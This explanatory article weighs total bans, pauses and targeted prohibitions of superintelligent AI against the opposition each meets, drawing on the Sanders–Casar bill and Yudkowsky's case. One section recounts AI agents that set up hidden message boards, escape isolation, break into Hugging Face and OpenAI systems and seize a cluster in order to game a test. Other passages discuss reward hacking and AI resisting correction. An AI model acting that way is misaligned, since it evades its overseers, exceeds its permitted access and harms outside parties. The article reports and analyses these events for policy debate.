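# Ban, pause or targeted prohibition: policy options for superintelligent AI and the opposition each meets

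## Superintelligence, frontier training and why limits are proposed

Superintelligence is a hypothetical form of artificial intelligence that would greatly outperform all people at essentially all cognitive tasks. Nobody has built it. Some of the largest AI companies hope to, and a growing number of researchers, legislators and campaigners want governments to stop or delay them. Some of these critics would end all AI development, while others would pause the training of the most advanced models or prohibit only superintelligence. Several company leaders have endorsed a milder option, a deliberate slowdown. The choice between these options depends a good deal on how companies make the models, how far present systems are from superintelligence, and why some of the people who build them fear what comes next.

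### How companies make a frontier model

A frontier model is one of the most capable AI models at a given time. It is a very long list of numbers, called weights, and training sets them. In the first stage, pretraining, the model processes enormous quantities of text, predicting each next fragment. After each error, a computer adjusts the weights so that the error would have been slightly smaller. In the second stage, reinforcement learning, the model attempts tasks, a grader scores the attempts, and the computer adjusts the weights to make high-scoring behavior more likely. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, credits this stage with teaching models to solve science problems, write code and act as helpful and harmless assistants. Kaplan is chief science officer of Anthropic, which makes the Claude models.

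Across the two stages, developers choose the text, the tasks and the grader, but they do not write the model's behaviour by hand. They learn how the model behaves by testing it, and much of the argument about safety starts from this.

A training run is the computation that produces a model, and its size is the total number of arithmetic operations it takes. Companies train models on specialised chips, mostly graphics processing units (GPUs), which they link by the tens of thousands in data centres. Solstice, a machine planned for Argonne National Laboratory near Chicago, will have 100,000 GPUs. That will make it the largest AI supercomputer in the US Department of Energy's laboratories, according to CSET (2025), a research centre at Georgetown University.

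Suppose each chip in a machine of that size can perform 10^15 operations a second, and training uses 40% of this capacity. The machine then performs roughly 4 × 10^19 operations a second. It reaches 10^25 operations, a threshold in the European Union's AI Act, in about three days, 10^26 in about a month and 10^27 in most of a year. Developers seldom publish their totals, but one outside guess puts Anthropic's Mythos Preview, a 2026 model, at around 10^27. Regulators like operation counts because a company can calculate one from its chips and schedule before the model exists. The count is only a loose guide to what the model will be able to do, since better methods get more out of the same number of operations.

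Few companies can pay for frontier training. Willison (2026), relaying figures from the *Financial Times*, put Anthropic's annualised revenue for July 2026 at $65 billion, up from $47 billion in May, and OpenAI's at over $40 billion. Companies spend this revenue on chips, use the chips to make better models, and earn more revenue from those models. Todd, in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, calculates that the frontier companies' revenue, excluding Google's Gemini, grew 3.2-fold in 2024 and 4.7-fold in 2025, and was growing at an eightfold annual rate in 2026. A limit on frontier training would therefore bind only a handful of very rich firms.

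### Present models, AGI and superintelligence

Current models are better than most people at some kinds of work and oddly unreliable at others. One common measure is the length of the tasks they can finish alone, based on how long the same task takes a person. In March 2024, Anthropic's best model could finish tasks of about four minutes. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* cites tracking by METR, a non-profit that tests AI systems, showing that this length has been doubling roughly every four months, compared with every seven months earlier. At the newer rate, the length grows eightfold in a year, compared with a little over threefold at the older rate.

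Artificial general intelligence (AGI) usually means AI that matches people across most cognitive work, but definitions vary, and this has begun to matter. Walker (2026) reports in *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* that when OpenAI released its Astra model on 3 September 2026, its president, Greg Brockman, said the model could be powerful enough to qualify. Whether he is right depends mostly on how much weight one gives to what such a model still does badly.

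Superintelligence is a step beyond AGI. A person can, at least in principle, check the work of a system about as good as a person, but nobody could count on catching the errors of a system far better than everyone. The companies have been open about aiming past AGI. By the time *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025), a scenario of rapid AI progress, appeared, the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic had all predicted AGI within five years, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had named "superintelligence in the true sense of the word" as the goal. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, prefers the phrase "a country of geniuses in a datacenter". In his June 2026 essay *Policy on the AI Exponential*, he thinks such a system is likely within a year or two if capability keeps rising with computing power as it has for a decade.

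People who want to prohibit superintelligence do not all mean the same thing by it. Senator Bernie Sanders, an independent from Vermont, describes it as a mind smarter than any human that can operate "independently beyond our control", which makes loss of control part of his description. The bill he later sponsored and a 2025 public statement against superintelligence each use different wording.

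### AI that builds AI

One route from AGI to superintelligence, called recursive self-improvement, might be short. AI research is cognitive work in which people think of an idea, write the code, run the experiment and decide what to try next. An AI system that does these things well can help design a system that does them better, which can then help design the next. Progress won't necessarily keep accelerating, because each improvement may be harder to find than the last, and experiments need chips however clever the researcher is. The Decoder reported that an Anthropic paper from June 2026 described the full version of this process, in which only computing power limits the pace.

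Amodei wrote in June that models produce most of the code at major AI companies. Research also takes judgement, which is harder than writing code to order, and Anthropic has tried to measure Claude's. In one internal experiment, the company compared Claude's choice of next step with a human researcher's at difficult points in real projects. Claude did as well as the human 51% of the time in November 2025 and 64% of the time by April 2026, according to The Next Web.

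In September 2026 Anthropic went further and published *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, which set out ways to track how much research AI performs, how well people oversee AI agents, and where the computing power goes. The figure that drew attention was Anthropic's estimate that Claude "leads" 26% of the company's AI research and development, as *Anthropic says Claude 'leads' 26 percent of its AI R&D work* (Campbell, 2026) reported. That estimate is for August, and Anthropic's figure for February was under 1%. The estimate is uncertain because Anthropic's own models did the rating, and "leads" still means working under human supervision.

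In November, METR published an outside check, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). A small METR team spent 11 weeks on internal performance data, staffing figures and employee surveys, and interviewed about 15 employees. It concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks at roughly twice the earlier pace. Faster growth in computing power did not explain the change, and METR tentatively estimated that AI assistance accounted for about 80% of it. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) lists reasons for caution. The speed-up ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on how the benchmarks are analysed, and it falls to 1.4 times when other companies' models are included. Anthropic also redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, so outsiders cannot rework the estimate. Even so, METR found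 no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year.

Five days later, a forecasting group called the AI Futures Project moved its forecasts to earlier dates. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) infers from METR's numbers that progress at Anthropic is now 1.7 times as fast as it would be without AI's help. Less than three months earlier, even the most aggressive version of the group's model gave less than a 4% chance of such a speed-up by November. The group now thinks a "superhuman AI researcher" will probably arrive in 2027 unless somebody deliberately and substantially slows the work. By this it means, roughly, that a company would rather fire all its human researchers and keep the automated ones than employ the world's best human team without any AI. The group gives a 35–65% chance that AI will outdo top experts at virtually all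 tasks before 2028.

Extending the recent rate of progress in a straight line gives a forecast of July or September 2027, while extending people's own reports of how much AI speeds up their work gives mid-2028. But the group names the METR report as its largest single source of evidence, and the case for 2027 is much weaker if the true speed-up is nearer 1.1 than 2. Mowshowitz (2026) acknowledges in *Quickly, There's No Time*, a survey of reactions, that there are many sceptics. The survey also includes Paul Christiano, a prominent AI alignment researcher, who thinks an AI takeover is possible within six to twelve months and wants a pause. The 2026 evidence supports fairly well the claim that AI now speeds up AI development at one leading company, with people still directing the work. Whether and when AI will develop AI without that direction is still a forecast.

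### The worry about control

Proponents of limits worry that developers cannot yet reliably control the AI systems they build, and that a mistake with a superintelligence might be irreversible.

Control is hard because reinforcement learning strengthens whatever behavior earned a high score, and the score only approximates what the developer wanted. The two usually coincide, but where they differ, the model may learn to earn the score in an unintended way, and the developer may not notice. Alignment is the problem of making a system's aims and conduct match what people intend, and no company claims to have solved it.

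The irreversibility argument is that an error with superintelligent AI might be impossible to correct. Engineers make aircraft safe partly by studying crashes, which works because the engineers are still alive and in control of the next design. A system much better than people at planning, persuasion and breaking into computers could prevent people from correcting it, leaving them no chance to design a replacement. Recursive self-improvement makes this risk worse because each generation of AI would shape the next. In the June paper, Anthropic acknowledged that rare flaws could compound in this way, "growing more frequent but less understood until we lose control of them". In December, Kaplan concluded that developers must avoid recursive self-improvement without human oversight, given how uncertain alignment still is.

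### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, OpenAI's agents (models that carry out tasks by taking actions on a computer) escaped a test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets for the public. Campaigners and legislators cite this event most often. The fullest summary is OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead*, published on 26 August 2026.

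OpenAI had meant to keep many of its agents apart from one another and off the internet during training. In May, the agents found that they could leave files for each other in internal software that their machines shared, and they turned it into a message board. By 26 May one had reached the internet. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reported that an internal team noticed some of this in late May and that a monitoring tool raised an alert on 27 June. When the shared software failed on 4 July, the security team rebuilt it, which wiped the board, and testing resumed. The people in charge of that response did not know what the board had been for, and by 8 July the agents had a new one.

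The test then under way asked agents to exploit flaws in software and retrieve a hidden answer. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the test's 898 tasks, and those 198 made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the board. Agents stuck on them looked for solutions elsewhere. On 10 July one found Hugging Face passwords and keys that users had exposed online, and over the next two days agents used these and several unknown software flaws to spread through Hugging Face's servers. From 13 July they also worked their way into OpenAI's own network and eventually gained full control of a research cluster there.

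Hugging Face detected the intrusion but did not know who was responsible. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), dated 16 July, reported unauthorised access to a limited set of internal datasets and several credentials, but found no sign of tampering with public models. The company's staff reconstructed events from a log of more than 17,000 actions. OpenAI connected the intrusion to itself only on 20 July, after an alert about its own systems, and disclosed the link publicly the next day.

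The agents broke in to cheat on the test, if they can be said to have motives. Most already had the right answer, but they kept going because they had read in published material about the test that a correct answer might not count unless they reached it by the intended route. OpenAI's version of the grader did not check the route, so the break-in earned no extra points.

Retellings have slightly exaggerated the incident. Walker's report says that over a thousand agents escaped during a safety exercise. OpenAI's summary gives no such number, and the exercise was a test of hacking ability, run with reduced safeguards. In later tests, adding the instructions and software that surround the public ChatGPT product reduced the models' tendency to compromise infrastructure by a factor of more than 100. OpenAI also believes that its current monitoring would have raised the alarm more than a day before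 the breach. Better practice would therefore probably have prevented this incident, but a leading company did not have it in place and missed warnings for weeks. The agents' written reasoning also shows that some of them recognised the break-in as outside their task. A few withdrew, while another paused over the question, then carried on when a fellow agent posted the word "GO".

OpenAI called the episode a "warning shot". It halted reinforcement learning on the models it was preparing for release, and its largest planned reinforcement learning run was still on hold in late August. Altman conceded that the company had "needed more time to catch up with safety, alignment, and security", Common Dreams reported. Other developers disclosed similar incidents. On 3 September, Sanders and Representative Greg Casar, a Texas Democrat, cited the breach when they announced their bill to ban superintelligence.

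### The opposing view

Opponents of limits argue that the danger is speculative and the benefits are large. No superintelligence exists, so nobody has observed one resisting correction, and the argument that it would do so extrapolates from much weaker systems. Walker notes that some critics regard talk of doom as another form of hype for the industry and want governments to address the effects AI is having on people now. The Hugging Face incident does not refute these objections, because people found and removed the intruders and the damage was modest. It is good evidence that developers can temporarily lose control of present models, but hardly any evidence about whether a loss of control could become permanent.

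In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that catastrophic risk from the company's models was low as of mid-July, but thought it plausible that the models had already crossed the company's own early-warning threshold. It is less clear how long such reassurance can last. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, a METR study published two weeks later, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) warn that models' AI R&D abilities are also getting harder to measure.

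Optimists about AI's benefits can cite people who also worry about its risks. Amodei expects AI to bring very fast economic growth and treatments for diseases that have none. He also sets out the standard argument against regulating early, which is that regulators often lack the information to weigh complicated trade-offs, and a law written before a danger is clear may add paperwork without addressing the danger. He thought this argument was right in 2023 and 2024 but thinks it no longer holds. His June 2026 proposal, modeled on aviation regulation, would require testing of the most powerful models and let the government block the release of any that fail.

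However, a power over release does not cover models that a company never releases. The model mainly responsible for the Hugging Face break-in, for example, was a research model that OpenAI never planned to release. To cover such models, a rule has to apply earlier, to the training run or to how a company uses a model internally.

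## How a total ban, a pause and a targeted prohibition differ

Most proposals to restrict AI before its release differ in what activity they forbid, whom they bind, how long they last, and what must be true before the activity may resume (the lifting condition).

In their pure forms, the three policies differ in scope and duration. A total ban stops all or nearly all advanced AI development and has no planned end. A pause halts training above some level and ends on a set date or when a stated condition is met. A targeted prohibition forbids superintelligence, or the traits thought to lead to it, and lets other AI development continue.

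| | What it forbids | Whom it binds | How long it lasts | What lifts it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Total ban | All or nearly all advanced AI development | Every AI developer | No planned end | Only repeal |
| Pause | Training above a stated level | Developers able to train above that level | Until a date or a condition | The date arrives or the condition holds |
| Targeted prohibition | Superintelligence, or traits thought to lead to it | Everyone, though only frontier developers come near the line | Indefinitely, or until a condition | Repeal, or the condition if there is one |

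Real proposals are rarely this tidy, and the column on whom a rule binds leaves out where the rule applies. A US statute binds companies working in the United States, but a developer in Paris or Shenzhen can continue unless its own government passes a similar law or joins a treaty.

The types also differ in what an inspector would have to check. A large training run needs a building full of chips, so an inspector can in principle find it and count its operations. Superintelligence is a property of the finished model, so everyone involved would have to agree on what test result counts as superintelligence, and then someone would have to test the model.

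### One training run under the three rules

Suppose a developer plans a training run of 2 × 10^26 operations, which would take about 58 days on the 100,000-chip machine described earlier. Suppose too that the finished model would greatly speed up the developer's AI research but would be worse than people at some ordinary tasks, such as interpreting a cluttered photograph.

Under a total ban, an AI developer cannot start a large training run. Shrinking the run a hundredfold probably would not help, since the ban covers nearly all advanced development, not just the largest models. The ban has no end date or condition for lifting it, but the developer could rent out its chips for weather simulation, lobby for repeal or move abroad.

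A pause on training above 10^25 operations also stops the run before it starts, because the developer knows the total in advance. If the pause took effect on day 29, the developer would have to stop with half the operations done and the model half-trained. Whether it could keep using that model would depend on how the pause was drafted. A pause with a threshold of 10^27 operations would allow the whole run.

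A pause leaves a developer more lawful work than a total ban does. The developer can train a model just under the threshold, with a twentieth of the planned operations, and work on methods that get more out of each operation. If better methods cut the operations needed to a third of the previous year's number every year, a lawful run could match the planned model in a little under three years. A pause meant to last longer than that would need a threshold that falls over time. The developer can also stockpile chips to use when the pause ends, which builds up an overhang.

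A prohibition on superintelligence alone lets the run go ahead for all 58 days. Whether the resulting model is legal depends on its test results and the wording of the law. If superintelligence means outperforming all people at essentially all cognitive tasks, the model is legal because it has trouble with photographs. The 2025 public statement against superintelligence sets a lower threshold, which Hardin (2026), in *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition*, gives as AI that can outperform all humans at "most" cognitive tasks. Under that definition, the model's legality depends on how many ordinary tasks it fails and how one counts tasks. If it is legal, the developer can sell it and use it to design a successor, and the prohibition has no effect until a later model meets the definition.

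A prohibition that also covers precursors to superintelligence would probably apply to a model that can greatly accelerate AI research, even if it is bad at photographs. The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, the bill from Sanders and Casar, lists six precursor traits and would bar anyone from developing, possessing, funding or deploying a system with even one of them. The first trait is the capacity to "automate or greatly accelerate" AI research, according to Reason's *Bernie Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’ ban would criminalize today’s AI* (2026).

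The developer might not discover the trait until late in the training run, though. A careful developer would save copies of the model along the way, test each for research ability, and stop when the ability appeared. It could then delete the model, try to train the ability out, or start again on something narrower, such as a system that only designs proteins. Casar has since suggested a "skinny bill" against recursive self-improvement alone. Depending on its wording, that bill might let the developer keep and sell the model but not use it to build the next one.

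Two provisions of the Sanders–Casar bill would stop this run. The first is an immediate pause on systems trained with 10^25 or more operations, as Stan (2026) reports in *Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators*. The second is the rule against precursors, which would still apply after the pause ended.

### Slowdowns, approval before release and limits on data centres

In a slowdown, the developer still carries out the run. It might start two months late, spread the work over four months instead of two, or stop more often to test. A slowdown does not have to forbid anything, and companies can in principle slow down without a law. Amodei, who calls this "pacing", and other company leaders endorsed a version of it in September 2026. When Sanders introduced his bill later that month, he rejected a slowdown as too weak, saying that a driver heading for a cliff should brake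 hard, not merely ease off the accelerator.

Requiring approval before release lets the government decide whether an AI system can be released, but does not restrict its training. A weaker policy requires only disclosure. A bill from Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal would require developers to give information about an AI system to a new evaluation programme in the Department of Energy before deploying it. The programme would analyse the information and contribute to recommendations for Congress, according to *The Hawley-Blumenthal AI Risk Evaluation Act* (2025) from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit concerned with the dangers of superintelligence.

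The hypothetical developer finishes its 58-day run under either rule. It can also use the model for its own research, unless the law treats internal use as a release.

Requiring permission to build would close that gap. Stan reports that under the Sanders–Casar bill, any company that builds or sells advanced AI would need a charter from a new Department of Artificial Intelligence once the pause ends. Advanced systems would also need federal approval before deployment, according to *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (Cappelletti, 2026). The bill therefore combines a permanent prohibition, a temporary pause and a licensing system, which helps explain why people describe it so differently.

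A limit on data centres restricts the supply of computing power but not its use. Sanders and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez have proposed such a limit in a separate bill (Noor, *Bernie Sanders and AOC introduce bill to pause building of new datacenters*). The bill would halt the building or upgrading of AI data centres until Congress passes a law that ensures safety and prosperity (Gizmodo, *Bernie Sanders Introduces Bill to Pause AI Data Center Construction*).

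The hypothetical training run would go ahead under that bill because the hardware it needs already exists. The developer would be hindered only later, when it wanted ten times as many chips. The limit would also restrict companies that train no models and need data centres only to run finished ones for their customers. The bill is therefore a slow and indiscriminate way to stop a dangerous training run. It makes more sense as a way to put pressure on Congress or as a response to the strain on electricity supply.

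### How one option turns into another

A pause with an end date expires without further action, while a pause with a lifting condition continues until the condition is met. The pause in the Sanders–Casar bill would end when the new department is fully staffed and has set clear rules. If Congress never funded the department, or a president left its top posts empty, the pause would work as a ban on frontier training, even though its sponsors had called it temporary. A deadlocked Congress would also leave the halt in the data centre bill in place.

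Legislators can keep a conditional pause from lasting indefinitely by adding a final date, after which it lapses unless they vote to renew it. But the pause might then lapse before anyone has learned how to control the models. Legislators therefore have to choose between risking a pause that lasts too long and risking one that ends too soon, and people who think superintelligence could kill everyone will prefer the first risk.

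A prohibition can also be temporary. The prohibition in the 2025 statement would end once there was a "broad scientific consensus" that developers will build superintelligence safely and stay in control of it, along with firm support from the public. If both conditions were met in 2031, the prohibition would have been a pause of about six years, but only on superintelligence, not on all frontier training. It would be permanent if scientists never agreed. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist who signed the statement, says in Hardin's announcement that it is "not a ban or even a moratorium in the usual sense" but a demand for adequate safety measures.

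Russell is right that the statement allows the prohibition to end. How likely it is to end depends on who can declare a consensus, which the statement doesn't specify. If a few dozen dissenting scientists could block that declaration, the prohibition would be much closer to a total ban than if a national academy could settle the question by vote.

Anthony Aguirre, who runs the Future of Life Institute, the group behind the statement, has proposed a different condition. Companies could build more intelligent, general and autonomous systems if they first showed a capable independent authority, with high assurance, that they had enough alignment, control and oversight. In *The new Sanders-Casar Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, Marcus (2026), a cognitive scientist and frequent critic of the AI industry, prefers this to a permanent ban because it gives companies a standard to meet and a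 reason to try.

Under Aguirre's wording, one developer could qualify while its rivals were still waiting, so the rule resembles a licence more than a pause. It could work as a ban if the authority set a standard that no company knew how to meet. Given the present state of alignment research, that might well happen for the most capable systems, at least at first.

The hardest distinction to maintain is between forbidding superintelligence and forbidding the work that might produce it. Nobody knows in advance which training run will produce a superintelligence, so if a law forbids only the outcome, the developer will already have broken it by the time a test reveals one. If those who fear permanent loss of control are right, punishing the developer at that point may be impossible.

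The blogger tsvibt (2024) raises the same difficulty in *What could a policy banning AGI look like?*, asking how a law could define AGI or an attempt to write one. One reply is that courts often work with vague definitions. They can decide after a killing whether it was murder or manslaughter, and society survives if they sometimes get it wrong. That reply is much less reassuring for a rule meant to prevent something irreversible.

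Nuclear inspectors track plutonium rather than wait for a bomb, and treat 8 kilograms as roughly the amount at which they can no longer rule out a weapon. A prohibition on superintelligence needs a comparable early limit, which could be a compute threshold, a list of forbidden abilities or both. However, companies can design their training to stay just under a compute threshold, while abilities are hard to measure and a short list may miss the one that matters.

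A long or loosely worded list of traits may instead cover models that already exist. When Sanders and Casar introduced their bill, they said that today's models "can automate research to build smarter AI", which is nearly the same as the first trait on their list. Reason concludes that, by the sponsors' own account, the bill would outlaw systems that the leading companies have already developed.

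A regulator could read the clause more narrowly, as covering only a model that automates the whole research process without human direction, though the words "greatly accelerate" might still cover a model that only helps with research. On the broad reading, a law aimed at superintelligence would stop frontier development now, with no end date. It would differ from a total ban mainly by allowing AI below the frontier.

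### How labels mislead

The public argument over the bill began before its text was available. On 3 September 2026, Sanders and Casar released a short summary, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, which described a ban on superintelligence and a pause on "advanced AI development" but gave no compute threshold. An accompanying press release from Sanders's office, *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, called the legislation "forthcoming".

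The same day, Andrew Curran, a commentator on X, posted that "All AI development in the United States will be paused". When Marcus reproduced the post, it had 309,000 views and Sanders's own had 111,000.

Curran's post left out the word "advanced", so anyone who saw only the post would reasonably have thought that Sanders wanted to halt the whole field. The sponsors' summary had already confined the pause to advanced AI. The sponsors later set the limit at 10^25 operations, a number Curran could not have known in early September. A model that reads hospital scans or spots credit card fraud typically needs far fewer operations, so its developer could carry on. Curran also wrote that violators "will face 20 years in prison", but Cappelletti later reported that 20 years was the maximum in some cases.

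Sanders's own post was misleading in another way. He called for an "immediate global PAUSE" on advanced AI development and said his legislation would do that, but an act of Congress cannot pause training in China. According to his office, the bill would direct the United States to seek international agreements against superintelligence, which is much less than a global pause. The post also left out the permanent ban, the part of the bill that Marcus opposes.

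Reporters and politicians also blur the difference between a pause and a slowdown. Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026) opens with "industry and government calls for a pause", although the company leaders had endorsed a slower pace that month. Sanders told the Associated Press that "It doesn't take a genius to say, 'slow it down'", while presenting a bill that would do much more than slow development. Even allies use different words. Russell says the 2025 statement is not a ban in the usual sense, but in the same announcement Max Tegmark, the Future of Life Institute's president, says that experts want to "ban" superintelligence.

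Opponents tend to describe proposals with the broadest label. Daniel Castro, president of the Washington technology policy think tank ITIF, responded to the Sanders–Casar bill by saying that "Banning advances in artificial intelligence would be a profound mistake" (ITIF, 2026). He argued that more capable AI could speed up medical breakthroughs and scientific research, raise productivity and lower costs for families.

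That objection applies in full to a total ban, but it applies to the bill only for benefits that need a model above the threshold or one with a forbidden trait. Those benefits could still be a large share of the total if the best medical research comes to depend on frontier models, but Castro would have to show that it does.

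## Stopping all advanced AI development

Almost nobody wants to end AI development altogether. A rare call to do so, *Why artificial intelligence must be stopped now*, appeared in October 2026 on Resilience, a website run by the Post Carbon Institute, an environmental non-profit. It objects that people are handing control of finance, warfare, medicine and agriculture to "algorithms with no moral capacity". That objection also applies to many systems other than frontier models, such as a bank's credit-scoring program. None of the main American bills would stop all AI development.

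An indefinite, worldwide halt to large training runs is the closest position to stopping all advanced AI development that has a detailed argument behind it. Eliezer Yudkowsky, the founder of MIRI, proposed one in 2023. In 2025, he and Nate Soares, MIRI's president, proposed a stricter one. It amounts to a total ban because it would stop nearly all advanced development with no planned end, though some existing AI could keep running.

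### Stop AI's demands

Even Stop AI, a protest group formed in 2024, does not necessarily want to ban all AI. Some of its members have blocked the doors of OpenAI's offices, but the group's written proposal calls for banning "just whatever is necessary to keep humanity alive."

The group wants governments to destroy every model at least as capable as GPT-4, which OpenAI released in March 2023, starting with anything trained on more than 10^25 operations. Better methods would soon make that limit obsolete, so the group also wants a limit of 10^12 operations for all neural networks. A modern AI chip performs that many in a few thousandths of a second. A small network that recognises handwritten digits might fit under the limit, but a model that analyses hospital scans almost certainly would not. The group may not have meant this, because it compares its figure with the speed of IBM's Watson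 computer, which is measured in operations per second, not total operations. It does accept severe consequences, though, and writes that "infrastructure collapse is better than human extinction". It would also ban all AI-generated text, images, audio and video.

Stop AI wants a permanent ban because nobody can prove by experiment that a smarter-than-human AI will stay safe forever. It also wants the regulators to be people who believe that controlling such an AI is impossible. Governments approve aircraft and medicines that could not meet this standard of proof, but neither can kill everybody. The argument therefore depends on how likely extinction is, and for that the group relies heavily on the AI companies' own warnings.

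Stop AI's wording has varied. In mid-2025 it demanded that the US government shut down OpenAI and "permanently ban the development of AGI", according to *Overview of recent international demonstrations against AI*. In January 2026 the group's online description of itself said it was calling for a permanent global ban on superintelligence, which is closer to a targeted prohibition. A month later, UnHerd's *Inside the AI resistance* (2026) still listed AGI among the things the group wanted to ban.

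### Yudkowsky's argument in 2023

Yudkowsky spent many years on the problem of making a superintelligence safe. According to a profile in TIME (2023), he came to doubt that anyone would manage it and decided to tell people not to build one. His best-known attempt is an article that TIME published on 29 March 2023, the day an open letter called for a six-month pause in training models more powerful than GPT-4. He did not sign the letter, which he thought asked for too little. His own case runs roughly as follows:

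1. A superintelligence built with anything like present methods and understanding would kill everyone.
2. Nobody can calculate in advance which training run will produce one, and a laboratory might cross the line without noticing.
3. Learning to build one safely could take thirty years or more, and a fatal mistake leaves no second attempt.
4. A company cannot end the danger by quitting, because the others will carry on.
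5. So all large training runs must stop, everywhere and indefinitely, under a ceiling on computing power that falls as methods improve.

Yudkowsky argues that nobody knows how to make an AI care about people, because present training produces a mass of numbers that nobody can read. He expects a superintelligence to pursue some other aim, to treat people's bodies and surroundings as raw material without hating anyone, and to win any conflict as easily as a chess program beats a ten-year-old. He thinks making it safe could reasonably take thirty years. This is a guess by analogy, based on half of the more than sixty years the field took to get from its first ideas to GPT-4.

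The ceiling has to fall because better methods get more out of each operation, which is also why a long pause would need a falling threshold. Yudkowsky would exempt no government or military. He would consider an exception for AI trained only on problems in biology, but would drop it if it complicated the rule at all.

Yudkowsky's case for halting all advanced AI development holds only if nobody knows how much computing power can be used safely. Someone could agree that superintelligence would kill everyone, yet believe that it needs at least a hundred times the computing power of today's largest training runs. That person could accept a much narrower pause, which would apply only to runs above a high threshold.

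### What the 2025 book added

In September 2025 Yudkowsky and Soares published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, which makes the same argument at length. The 2023 article had concentrated on chips and training runs, but the book also calls for an end to research that could lead to superintelligence. Its online supplement *What Would It Take to Shut Down Global AI Development?* outlines laws against publishing certain AI research or running certain experiments, and a halt to the production of specialised AI chips. Yudkowsky and Soares write that, because nobody knows where the critical thresholds are, preventing superintelligence "essentially amounts to stopping AI research and development entirely".

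One proposal would let individuals own up to eight of the top AI chips of 2024 without monitoring. Few hobbyists would notice the limit, since nine such chips would cost at least $270,000. *But you're advocating control of how many advanced AI computer chips*, from If Anyone Builds It, admits that something would be lost. It argues, however, that setting the limit too low would hamper a few people's interesting projects, while setting it too high would kill everyone.

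Eight chips seem to pose little risk today because they would need about a century to complete a training run of 10^25 operations, assuming each performs 10^15 operations a second and training uses 40% of that capacity. But if training methods became three times as efficient every year, after five years the same chips could train an equivalent model in about five months. A limit on chips alone would have to keep falling until it covered ordinary computers, which is the best reason to restrict research as well.

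In some respects the later proposal is milder in tone. Existing AIs such as ChatGPT could keep running on monitored chips, and the proposal calls its ideas first drafts. *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, from If Anyone Builds It, describes its thresholds as guesses and allows that governments might prefer to take smaller steps first.

### Would it kill everyone?

In *A.I.'s Prophet of Doom Wants to Shut It All Down*, a 2025 New York Times profile, Yudkowsky tells the reporter that there is a 99.5% chance AI will kill him. Other worried researchers give much lower figures. *The Problem* (Bensinger, tanagrabeast and colleagues, 2025), MIRI's introduction to the subject, quotes Geoffrey Hinton, one of the most cited scientists in the field, offering 10% over twenty years as a reasonable number for governments. In 2024 Hinton put the risk at more than 50%. *Why don't people take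 the AI prophets of doom more seriously?* (Wennerberg, 2026) quotes Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment work at Anthropic, as putting the chance that AI kills all humans within a decade at over 10%.

Yudkowsky and Soares base their estimate partly on an analogy with evolution. Natural selection favoured survival and reproduction, yet it produced people who crave ice cream. Training that favours helpfulness could likewise produce an AI with strange aims that appear only in new surroundings. In *The Case for AI Doom Rests on Three Unsettled Questions*, a review of their book, Kraus (2025) objects that no engineer paused evolution to check the results and make changes. He also thinks people could use AI to speed up alignment research. Yudkowsky and Soares reply that an AI able to solve alignment would itself be too dangerous to trust, and that people cannot tell right proposals from wrong ones.

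Events since the review have slightly strengthened Kraus's argument. By Anthropic's estimate, Claude led about a quarter of the company's AI research and development in August 2026, so models can already be very useful to researchers without killing them. Alignment is a harder case, though, because an AI's idea for making models safe might appear to work and then fail when it mattered. It is easier to tell whether an idea for making them faster works.

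In *Why AI Won't Kill Us by 2030, and Probably Ever*, the physicist Kaveh (2026) accepts that superintelligence is possible but argues that a hostile one would not be certain to defeat humanity, because hauling materials takes time and a coordinated global attack is hard to prepare in secret. He complains that extinction scenarios contain tens of thousands of words on computer science but only two or three vague paragraphs on how the killing would happen. Yudkowsky had already argued in 2023 that an AI would not have to start by building factories, since laboratories make proteins to order from emailed DNA sequences. Kaveh's objection is a stronger argument against extinction by a particular early date than against extinction at any time.

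Mechanize, a company whose critics say its work will destroy the world, calls the whole case unfalsifiable in an essay that a LessWrong user reposted as *Mechanize Work's essay on Unfalsifiable Doom*. The company has an obvious interest in saying so, but the complaint has some force, because a believer can dismiss every well-behaved model as too weak to count. Yudkowsky's record also hurts the case, since he once predicted that nanotechnology would destroy humanity by 2010. The Guardian's *If Anyone Builds it, Everyone Dies review* (2025) mentions this but points out that a person can be "overconfident, inconsistent, a serial doom-monger, and still be right".

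Near-certainty is not well supported, then, but a much lower probability of extinction can still justify a drastic policy. Suppose that enforcing a halt carries a 10% chance of a nuclear war that kills half of humanity, an expected loss of 5% of the people now alive. A halt that works is clearly better than a 99.5% chance that superintelligence kills everyone, and still better than a 10% chance, but worse than a 2% chance. Lower estimates also make milder policies more attractive. At 10%, a rule that halved the danger without any risk of war would have the same expected loss as the halt. Anyone who gives weight to future generations will tolerate more risk of war than these figures imply, because extinction would prevent those generations from existing.

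### Would testing give warning?

Yudkowsky and Soares think developers can't count on training larger models step by step and stopping in time, because they won't see the danger coming. They argue that any AI people can safely test is unable to kill them, so its good behaviour is poor evidence of how the first AI able to kill them will behave. They compare relying on such tests to expecting a spacecraft to survive near Mars because it passed its tests on Earth.

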